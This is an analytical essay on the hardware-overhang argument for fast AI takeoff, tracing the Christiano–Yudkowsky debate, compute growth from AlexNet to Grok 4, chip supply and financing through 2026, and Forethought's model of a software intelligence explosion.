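*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay from December 2018, turned Grace's doubt into a claim about how researchers behave. According to the essay, Bostrom's hardware overhang requires researchers to "leave money on the table" by developing a very promising AI for years on modest machines, then scaling it up just when it needs almost no further work. The author expected them to run any promising system on nearly the largest machines they could get. Hardware would then limit how fast they could test and adjust the system, so progress would be gradual.

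This objection assumes that researchers can tell which systems are promising. In the history Moravec described, they could not show this to their funders, and AI programs stayed on weak machines for thirty years. A large stock of unused hardware built up, even though nobody thought they were passing up a profit. The objection is therefore strong for an AI that is already useful or visibly improving, but weak for one that looks like a failure until its last missing part is added.

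In 2018, one could have tested Bostrom's argument by comparing the computing power used in the largest AI experiments with the most that a rich company could afford. A gap that stayed wide would have supported him, but if it narrowed as results improved, that would have supported his critics, even if the gap was still wide. The narrowing would have shown that success attracted more hardware well before AI reached human level.

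The essay's author granted that a finished AI might absorb a library very quickly, but thought this content overhang had little to do with the speed of takeoff. In the author's view, that speed depended on how long researchers needed to get from one version of the AI to a better one, and fast reading would not shorten that time if the difficulty lay in the design. A reader added that text written by and for people might help an AI less than data from its own interactions with the world. If either was right, an AI that had just read everything should still need new designs to make its next large gain.

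The essay also questioned whether extra hardware would help quickly, because working out how to divide an algorithm's work among many processors can take a long time. Bostrom had assumed that adding hardware was equivalent to making progress. Without human-level AI to test, the best available check was to run the leading AI methods on ten or a hundred times as many processors and measure the gain.

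The essay argued less successfully against the idea of one last insight, calling it grossly implausible and inconsistent with sixty years of slow, steady progress in AI, but offering no measurement of that progress. A reader replied, also without a measurement, that AI's progress had looked quite jumpy and that narrow programs had recently gone from below human level to above it in short periods.

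AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from the same year, does offer one. It measures a jump in technology by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years in any technology, though it knew of other likely cases. Its chart of chess programs shows a jump of a little over five years in 2007. These figures make a jump from one last insight an exception that needs its own evidence, though they don't rule it out.

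AI Impacts also discussed the copying that made the classical form of the argument so alarming. A developer who finishes a new audio player can put it on millions of machines at once, but this changes little because most of those machines already have a player that is almost as good. Likewise, a developer could run many copies of a new AI model after training, but they would replace many copies of an earlier model.

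### A slightly worse version first

A reader commenting on the critique linked to *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano's February 2018 essay. Its central claim was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already change the world. Christiano stated this as a prediction about world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expected it to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

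Christiano called this a slow takeoff, though it could still take only a few years and would bring large effects sooner than a fast one. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account by the blogger Scott Alexander.

The part of Christiano's argument most relevant to hardware concerns money. He reasoned that if a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that could merely transform the world. The owner would have had six months of enormous profits. By this reasoning, a thousandfold overhang in training hardware means that developers passed up about ten profitable doublings of spending in a row.

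Christiano also answered the reading group's threshold reply. If a general ability to learn is extremely useful, developers will want it as early as possible, so the first AI to have it will be slow and expensive, with little spare hardware to expand into. AI Impacts made a similar point with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be a great leap in speed but not in value for money.

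Christiano's argument depends on the premise that a system with most of the technology would have a large part of the effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this premise when the two discussed the essay in an online debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He answered that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also returned to the nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more but grows without limit if it leads to 1.001, even though the two reactors are almost identical.

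Christiano conceded in 2018 that nuclear weapons were probably the best counterexample, but he thought they had special causes. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, and the outcome of a war depends heavily on explosive power. He wanted to see comparably specific reasons why AI would be another exception.

The closest precedent for a sudden jump in AI was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Alexander wrote that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spacecraft. If AI is similar, one more increase in hardware might have effects that earlier increases of the same size did not have. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting apes for science or technology, so they could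 have had an unused capacity for both. Alexander compared this to a company that makes excellent products for years, then opens its first sales department and suddenly sells millions. AI developers, Christiano argued, want their systems to be useful and would not neglect an easy improvement for that long.

The reply is a reason to think the apes may be a poor guide, but it does not show that usefulness will rise smoothly when people aim for it. Korzekwa (2022) looked at earlier inventions in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* and found support for both sides, though he had not checked his patterns rigorously. Lesser-known advances come before many famous ones, as Christiano would expect. But the first version of a technology almost always has very little practical value, and it then improves very quickly. A weak early version may therefore not earn the profits that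 were supposed to pay for the next step.

Christiano's test of world output could not settle the dispute in 2018 because economic growth had not yet sped up, but AI budgets were easier to observe. Yudkowsky thought an AI might persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling up when a slightly worse one had not. If he was right, spending on the largest training runs should stay low for years and then jump by a large factor after one exciting result, as developers used up a backlog of hardware all at once. Christiano's view implied that spending would rise in smaller steps, with the returns from each model paying for the next.

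## How deep learning took up the available hardware

The evidence on Yudkowsky's and Christiano's predictions about spending begins in 2012 with the success of deep learning. Deep learning means training models that pass an input through many layers of simple calculations. From 2012 to 2025, the computation used in the largest known training run grew about a billionfold.

### From two gaming cards to Grok 4

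The growth began with AlexNet, a 2012 model that identified objects in photographs. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games, roughly $1,000 worth of hardware. *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, estimates how much computation this took:

2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 475,000 seconds × 33% = about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The 33% is an assumption about how much of a card's top speed training really uses.

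OpenAI made similar estimates for other well-known results and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. From 1959 to 2012, doubling had taken about two years, in line with Moore's law. At that pace, compute would have grown only sixfold in the roughly five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

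Before 2012, few AI researchers used graphics processors. For the next two years most projects used one to eight, because few laboratories were set up to train on more. Researchers then moved to 10 to 100 chips, but the usual method of having each chip process different examples gave diminishing returns. By 2017 new training methods and purpose-built AI chips had raised this limit. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers continually finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

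Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this speed could not last, because the experiments would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI thought the hardware behind the largest runs of 2018 had cost single-digit millions of dollars. If it cost $5 million, compute kept growing tenfold a year, and a dollar bought 50% more computing each year, the hardware for one run would cost over $1 trillion within seven years. The whole world spent about that much on hardware annually at the time.

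Growth in training compute did slow. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and its current figure for leading language models is fivefold a year since 2020. As of mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Cheaper chips, longer runs and bigger budgets

A developer can get more training compute by waiting for cheaper chips, training for longer or paying for a larger cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 49% annual improvement in computing per dollar, this means training compute should have grown about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly.

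Longer runs account for part of the rising cost, because Epoch AI charges each run for the share of the cluster's life that it uses up. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The remaining 2.5-fold growth in cost must come from more expensive clusters. Since the factors multiply, their shares of the growth come from their logarithms:

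| What grew | Growth per year | Share of the growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.49-fold | About a quarter |
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold | About a fifth |
| Cost of the cluster | 2.5-fold | Just over half |

Higher spending, including the cost of longer runs, therefore explains about three quarters of the growth. The split is approximate because the figure for computing per dollar covers a shorter period than the others. Spending would still explain about 60% of the 4.4-fold long-run growth if it rose only 2.4-fold a year, as it does for large models in an older Epoch AI series.

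Epoch AI also breaks down the growth since 2018 by physical cause. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and training time 1.53-fold. The increase in chips contributed the most, about 40%. Faster chips don't necessarily make computing cheaper, because they may also cost more.

Training time cannot keep growing for long. Instead of planning a run longer than about nine months, a developer would usually do better to start later with newer chips and methods, and Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and the other two trends continued, training compute would grow about 3.7-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold.

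### Why extra chips helped at once

Developers kept paying because the results were predictable. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers found that loss falls along a smooth curve, or scaling law, as long as the model and the amount of text grow along with the compute. A simple version is:

loss = *E* + *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ

*C* is training compute, *E* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and *a* and *b* are constants that developers estimate from small runs. If *b* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the loss by 11%.

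A company can therefore train several small models, fit the curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a model a hundred times as expensive before buying the chips to train it. Each new batch of chips improves a kind of model that developers already know how to build, so they don't have to wait for the insight that the classical argument assumed was missing.

The best-known demonstration was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about the model, it was more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network. The gains from size continued, although most people, including the essay's author, had expected them to shrink or even reverse. GPT-3 could also attempt an unfamiliar task after seeing a few examples of it. These results weakened the reply to Grace that programs below human level might be unable to learn much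 from extra text and hardware.

Predicting GPT-3's loss was easier than judging its value. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a retrospective from two years later, many researchers dismissed the model as a colossal waste because it was over a hundred times as large as its predecessor but raised benchmark scores only moderately. Scaling laws also don't predict the loss at which a model will acquire a particular skill, so Yudkowsky's threshold could still lie further along the curve.

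The curve resembles Vinge's half-joking law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware it runs on. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities shows a similar pattern. Since September 2024 the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year, while the compute and methods behind it have improved exponentially. The points are an artificial unit, though, and a gain of a few points may matter a great deal in practice.

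Methods also improved gradually. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training a model to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved by a factor of about 11 over the same period. The gain from methods was large, but researchers could use each improvement as it arrived.

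The Transformer, the design behind GPT-3, is the nearest thing to a sudden insight in this period. OpenAI estimated that the 2017 experiments that introduced it used only about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet. GPT-3 used around 40,000 times as much as those experiments. The discovery took little compute and made a great deal of extra hardware useful, as in the classical argument, but it took three years for anyone to apply it at the scale of GPT-3.

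### GPT-3 and the unspent budgets

In the 2020 post "Are we in an AI overhang?", Andy Jones argued that developers could already build far more powerful systems than GPT-3. He used "overhang" to mean that people have been able to build world-changing AI for some time but have not realized it. He thought GPT-3 would make them realize it, and that Google, Facebook and others would start projects a hundred times as large within months.

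Jones based his case on a comparison of budgets. GPT-3's training had cost perhaps $5 million in computing and another $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on equipment and buildings. At GPT-3's prices, the computing for a run 100 times larger would cost $500 million, less than half of 1% of the three companies' combined annual spending. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones considered much further from the market.

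Jones also thought computing might be much cheaper than it had been for GPT-3. He calculated that a day of computing at one petaFLOP per second would cost about $1,000 on data-center chips and $25 on gaming cards. He doubted that anyone could reach the lower figure, because if they could, GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner. Combining the two savings, he expected existing technology budgets to support a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in the near term.

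Jones considered what might prevent this. Connecting 500,000 chips is much harder than connecting 500, and competition might drive profits so low that companies would not invest. Chips were also in limited supply. GPT-3's chips had cost about 1% of the quarterly data-center revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier. A run a hundred times as large would therefore need about three months' worth of those sales, and several companies attempting one at once could exhaust the supply. Jones thought manufacturers would struggle to increase production within months.

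The rapid jump did not happen, and nine months later nobody had announced a training run close to a hundred times as large as GPT-3's. Jones called his own post "shrill" and wrote that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". He still believed the money was there, but persuading the people who controlled it had been much harder than he expected. One possible reason, suggested by a reader of the original post, was that the leaders of Google's AI laboratories did not believe human-level AI would come from making existing models larger. Even in May 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, released a model meant to replicate GPT-3 rather than surpass it.

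At fivefold growth a year, a hundredfold increase in compute takes almost three years. Jones was closer on the eventual size and price. Grok 4, released five years after GPT-3, used about 1,600 times as much compute. Jones had expected a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3 to cost about $1 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the most advanced models in its data cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

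The overhang in 2020 was mostly of money, the "investment overhang" in the model of backfire risks. If millions of suitable chips had been idle, a company could have started a huge training run as soon as its executives approved it. Instead, it had to order new chips from a supplier with limited capacity, put them in data centers and learn how to make them work together.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest cloud companies' total capital spending fell slightly, from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, according to the investment company Vanguard. This suggests they first moved existing budgets toward AI. Their capital spending then rose to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026.

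Yudkowsky's picture of money arriving after one exciting result fits chip sales in 2023 fairly well. Christiano's steps fit the largest training runs better, because their compute kept growing at about the same rate before and after ChatGPT. But he had expected revenue from AI models to fund their successors, and early on the money came from investors and from profits on other products.

### Who has the chips in 2026

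Epoch AI measures the world's supply of AI computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip that became the standard for AI in 2023. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta were probably using less than half of the world's supply.

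This leaves a lot of computing power outside the leading laboratories, but little of it appears to be idle. Other companies use it to run their own language models, generate images and video, or choose what people see on social media. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the chips running at the end of 2025. If so, taking over every other chip in the world would have multiplied OpenAI's computing power by only 7 to 10. At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases that much in about fifteen to seventeen months.

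The largest AI data center has doubled in size about every seven months since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that time, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis held 100,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2026, the largest site was its neighbor, Colossus 2, with 1.5 million. If each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and training uses 30% of this speed, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in about thirteen days.

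A developer with such a cluster could therefore train a much larger model than Grok 4, and some may have done so without publishing the figures. Developers also need computing power to serve their customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand, so paying users faced limits and outages. The company agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026.

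*AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes power for data centers as the main constraint in 2024 and 2025 and chip production as the main one in 2026. Demand for the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, was about three times their capacity. Customers had booked all of its newest line until 2028. Fast memory was also scarce, and SK Hynix, which makes it, thought the shortage might last until 2030.

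Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the amount of text the world's chips could process with a fixed model was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the amount users wanted processed was growing roughly tenfold. The demand figure is very uncertain because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are. Models that need less computation may also meet much of the demand without more chips.

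In late 2026 the evidence was mixed on whether AI chips were still scarce. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated on November 18, still describes demand as greater than supply. Less than two weeks later, Parekh's newsletter piece *AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was handing back some chips, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) was cutting the rents it charged for chips, and investors feared a glut. Unrented chips would be a small hardware overhang of the ordinary kind. But the reports do not show that large numbers were unused, and lower rents would also attract new customers.

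### Who pays for them

A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion before it opens, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The companies can no longer easily cover spending at this rate from their own businesses.

Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing 70% a year, while the cash from their operations was growing 23%. On those trends, spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. To spend more than they take in, companies must use savings, borrow or sell shares.

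Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's data centers and chips. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google-designed AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part pays 8.5%.

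Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Revenue supports this view. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rate had risen from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. But in October, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that lenders were becoming noticeably more fearful. A lender that accepted Anthropic's debt early in the year might refuse a much larger loan later.

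The companies no longer have the unspent budgets that Jones saw in 2020. GPT-3's computing bill was about 0.005% of the $100 billion a year he attributed to three large companies. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1% of the world's economic output, so a hundredfold increase would take nearly all of that output.

### Longer waits for larger clusters

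Even a developer with unlimited money would have to wait for chips and buildings. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using its results, for a laboratory's total investment in computing:

| What the developer must do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
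| Build a data center | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the time it takes to build a cluster. According to the essay, this delay will slow the growth of compute because investors facing uncertain returns prefer to expand in steps. They pay for one cluster, wait to see what its models earn, and then decide whether to build another. The longer each cluster takes to build, the later they can make that decision.

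OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the company would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because a laboratory can devote a larger share of its existing computing to training.

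The essay also gives reasons to doubt its estimate. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. A government could order the equipment for several stages at once, and better tests of a model's economic value might let investors decide without waiting for sales. Epoch AI thought the effect could plausibly be only half as large as it had estimated, but still expected a slowdown.

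By 2026 lenders were not waiting for earlier clusters to pay off, as this argument assumes investors would. Much of Anthropic's nearly $50 billion of debt was in place before its revenue jumped. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, which is faster than the growth rate the essay started from. The shortage of chips fits the argument better. TSMC had spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and a new factory takes two to four years or longer to build, so chip production could not rise quickly when orders surged.

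### The classical premises after deep learning

The classical argument assumes that hardware grows cheaper and more plentiful whether or not anyone can build human-level AI. This was true in 2012, when gamers had paid for the development of the chips that AlexNet needed. Computing per dollar is still improving quickly, but AI now drives much of the investment in hardware. Huxiu reports that AI has become the largest user of computer memory and the resulting shortage was expected to cut personal computer sales by 11% in 2026. If AI had stopped improving in 2020, the world would probably have far fewer chips suited to training it.

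The premise that more hardware makes AI more capable has held up best. Shulman and Sandberg had to assume it, and scaling laws later strongly supported it. But the gains diminish as hardware is added, and a developer also needs enough data and a way to make many chips work together.

The record most clearly contradicts the premise that the software arrives late and in a single step. From AlexNet onward, developers spent billions of dollars scaling up a promising design and sold many intermediate versions, rather than keeping it on small machines until it was nearly human. This matches the expectations set out by Grace and in the 2018 critique of Bostrom. It doesn't rule out a future method that is far more efficient than current ones, and even the largest known training run is small compared with what the world's chips could compute. At 30% of their top speed, the chips running at the end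 of 2025 could do about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, around 300 times what was needed to train Grok 4.

There was a hardware overhang around 2012. Powerful graphics cards were already on sale, AI researchers rarely used them, and two were enough for a breakthrough. But the program that ran on those two cards could only label photographs, and researchers needed about five years of engineering to learn to use thousands of chips together. The overhang sped up AI research for several years without causing anything like a takeoff.

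The case for an overhang in 2020 is stronger for money than for hardware. Large companies could have paid for a training run a hundred times the size of GPT-3, but most of the chips needed for several such runs did not yet exist. The gap between the runs companies could pay for and the runs they carried out shrank over about five years, as executives changed their minds about spending and suppliers expanded production.

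The remaining premise of the classical argument is that whoever controls the new software can quickly obtain much more hardware. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 shows that a rich developer can add some 300,000 H100-equivalents by renting them from a competitor. With a far better method, such a developer might outbid other users for several times that amount within months. It would have to wait for factories to make more chips before it could expand much beyond the existing supply.

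## Overhangs that scaling did not remove

An overhang can exist even when few AI chips are idle, as was the case by 2026. A developer who finishes training a model can run a great many copies of it on the training cluster within days. A better method can also raise the output of every existing chip, including those in use for other work.

### From one training run to a million copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Let *N* be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* the number of tokens in its training text. To generate one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2*N* operations. To learn from one token, it does about three times as much, because it has to run the model and then work backwards to find how each parameter should change. This gives:

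training compute ≈ 6*ND*

compute to generate one token ≈ 2*N*

tokens the same compute can generate ≈ 6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*

In the time a cluster takes to train a model, it can use that model to generate about three times as much text as the model was trained on, regardless of the model's size.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens over 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same cluster could generate 90 trillion tokens, or about 10 million a second. That is enough to run a million copies of the model, each writing 10 tokens (about seven words) a second, nearly three times as fast as people usually talk. If the developer had finished the same training in 50 days on a cluster twice as large, it could run two million copies at the same speed.

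The real number would be smaller, partly because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. To generate a token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, and an H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Engineers keep the chip busy by having it serve many users at once, so that they all share each fetch. But each copy also needs its own record of the text it has processed so far, and fetching those records takes time.

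Reasoning models also write long workings before they answer. If nine tokens in ten go into workings, a copy has to generate 100 tokens a second to deliver 10 tokens of finished work. And a company with paying customers cannot take all its chips away from them. The table applies these corrections one after another, with a plausible figure for each:

| Correction | Assumption | Copies left |
|---|---|---|
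| None | Generation is as efficient as training | 1,000,000 |
| Lower efficiency | Generation gets a quarter as much out of each chip | 250,000 |
| Long reasoning | One token in ten is finished work | 25,000 |
| Existing customers | Half of the chips go on serving them | 12,500 |

The correction for reasoning is debatable. People also think before they write, so someone who counts the workings as thought would leave the correction out and get 125,000 copies. Another correction would raise the number of copies, because the formula 6*ND* covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and the computer strengthens whatever worked. If developers complete both stages within the same 100 days and the second takes as much compute as the first, the cluster must be twice as large, and it can run twice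 as many copies.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might advance, modeled takeoff in his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In his model, AI takes over a task only when someone has trained a capable enough system and has enough chips to run it. He measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could do all of them. His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute and about three years, with roughly a one-in-four chance that it would take less than a year. Takeoff in the model does not depend on a stock of unused hardware, because developers keep buying chips and putting them to work.

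More recent work concentrates on AI systems that do research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that soon after AI can do a researcher's whole job, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), assumes 30 AI systems for each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 systems doing 900 times as much thinking as its human researchers. If thinking at human speed takes 10 tokens a second, these systems would generate 9 million tokens a second, almost exactly what the cluster in the example could produce before any corrections.

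A similar calculation works for chips already in use. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If its model used 500 billion parameters per token and the chips ran at 10% of their top speed, they could generate 170 million tokens a second, enough for 17 million copies. The deductions for reasoning and customers would leave 850,000 copies. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

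As AI Impacts pointed out about copying in general, most of these chips would have been running an earlier model anyway. The 12,500 copies matter little if each is only slightly better than the one it replaces, but much more if the old model needed a person to check every step and the new one can finish the job alone. Counting copies therefore supports the case for a sudden change only where a small gain in ability lets people delegate much more work.

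### Newer programs on older machines

Better methods can raise the number of copies again without new hardware. In 2020 a LessWrong user called hippke tried to measure this effect in chess in the post *Measuring hardware overhang*. hippke ran Stockfish 8, a leading free chess program, with its computing power reduced to match the personal computers of earlier years. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a 200-point lead can expect to score about 75% against their opponent.

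With modern hardware and tournament time limits, Stockfish 8 played at a rating of about 3,400. With only the computing power of a 1997 PC with a 300 MHz Pentium II processor, it still played at about 3,000, some 200 points above Kasparov's rating when he played Deep Blue. hippke estimated that it would fall to Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, a PC processor from 1994. By this estimate, ordinary PCs were powerful enough for world-class chess three years before an IBM supercomputer beat Kasparov. hippke put the overhang at two to three orders of magnitude in computing power, or about ten years.

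Programmers improved their chess programs a little at a time, so nobody experienced this overhang as a sudden jump. Deep Junior had already closed part of the gap by 2003. The experiment measured what 1994 hardware could do with software from more than two decades later, and almost any old machine would look underused by that standard.

Chess may also exaggerate how well new AI methods would work on old chips. hippke found that chess programs based on neural networks, which resemble current AI more closely than Stockfish 8 does, lost more of their strength on slow hardware. Algorithms for some problems also hardly improve. Forethought cites a study of algorithms across computer science in which close to half of the algorithm families had barely become more efficient at large problems over several decades, while about a quarter took less than a year on average to double in efficiency.

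Language models are among the fast improvers. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese model with downloadable weights, using about a fiftieth of the compute. This cost about $500,000 and took roughly half the compute OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Magic needed 48 times less compute than DeepSeek to predict private code equally well, 45 times less for research papers and 127 times less for mathematical reasoning.

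Magic then used ten times as much compute, costing about $4 million, to train a model that predicted text better than any open model. It calculated that an equally good model would have cost over $100 million with DeepSeek's methods. A fiftyfold gain equals more than two years of growth in training compute at the recent pace, and anyone who learned these methods could use them on rented chips. But Magic compared its model with open ones, and laboratories that keep their methods secret may already have found many of the same improvements. If so, they have less to gain on their own chips.

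Running costs are falling quickly too. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Chips that improve by 49% a year explain a factor of about 1.5 in the 13-fold annual decline. The remaining factor of nearly 9 includes thinner profit margins as well as better software, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of only about 3 for algorithms alone.

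These improvements rarely form a backlog, because companies adopt them within months and customers ask for more. A large backlog would build up only if methods improved much faster than people could adjust to them.

### AI research on a fixed stock of chips

One way that could happen is a software intelligence explosion. Forethought simulates one by holding compute constant from the moment AI can do all AI research. Better software then makes the AIs more productive at research, and they improve the software further.

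The model combines the researchers' thinking with the compute they have for experiments:

research input = (thinking)^α × (experiment compute)^(1 − α)

Since compute is fixed, only thinking can grow. Whether progress speeds up depends on *r*, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Each time software doubles in efficiency, the time needed for the next doubling changes as follows:

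next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

The constant *p* measures how much researchers add when they work in parallel. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI researchers' ability to find them.

Forethought assumed that software efficiency had recently doubled every three months and that AI researchers would at first make software progress about eight times as fast. It attributed half of all recent AI progress to software, so three years of AI progress would take six years of software progress, or 24 doublings. If *p* is 0.5 and *r* stays constant, those doublings take:

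| *r* | Time for three years of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months |
| 1.0 | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 29 months |

Forethought's median for *r* was 1.2, but its range ran from 0.4 to 3.6. The full model also lowers *r* as software approaches the best that physics and mathematics allow. Forethought guessed that this limit lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can do all AI research. It ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges and estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, about a 40% chance of the same progress within four months, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress within one year.

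Three years of progress would mean a thousandfold gain in effective compute. Forethought used an estimate by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain might give developers 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers would then have 30 million on the same chips. This would be a hardware overhang in the report's original sense, since the computers could have run those 30 million researchers all along.

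The main objection is that research also needs chips for experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better model has to test it, usually by training smaller models. If thinking increases 900-fold and the number of chips stays the same, each hour of thinking has only 1/900 as much compute for experiments. Forethought had already allowed for much of this when it estimated that 900 times as much thinking would produce only eight times as much progress. It drew partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from twofold to twentyfold.

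It also cited interviews from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in which researchers expected to work 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If each further tenfold cut slowed them by the same proportion, researchers with a 900th of their compute would work at about a fifth of their normal pace. But nobody has tried to do AI research under such conditions, and this pattern may break down long before a 900-fold cut.

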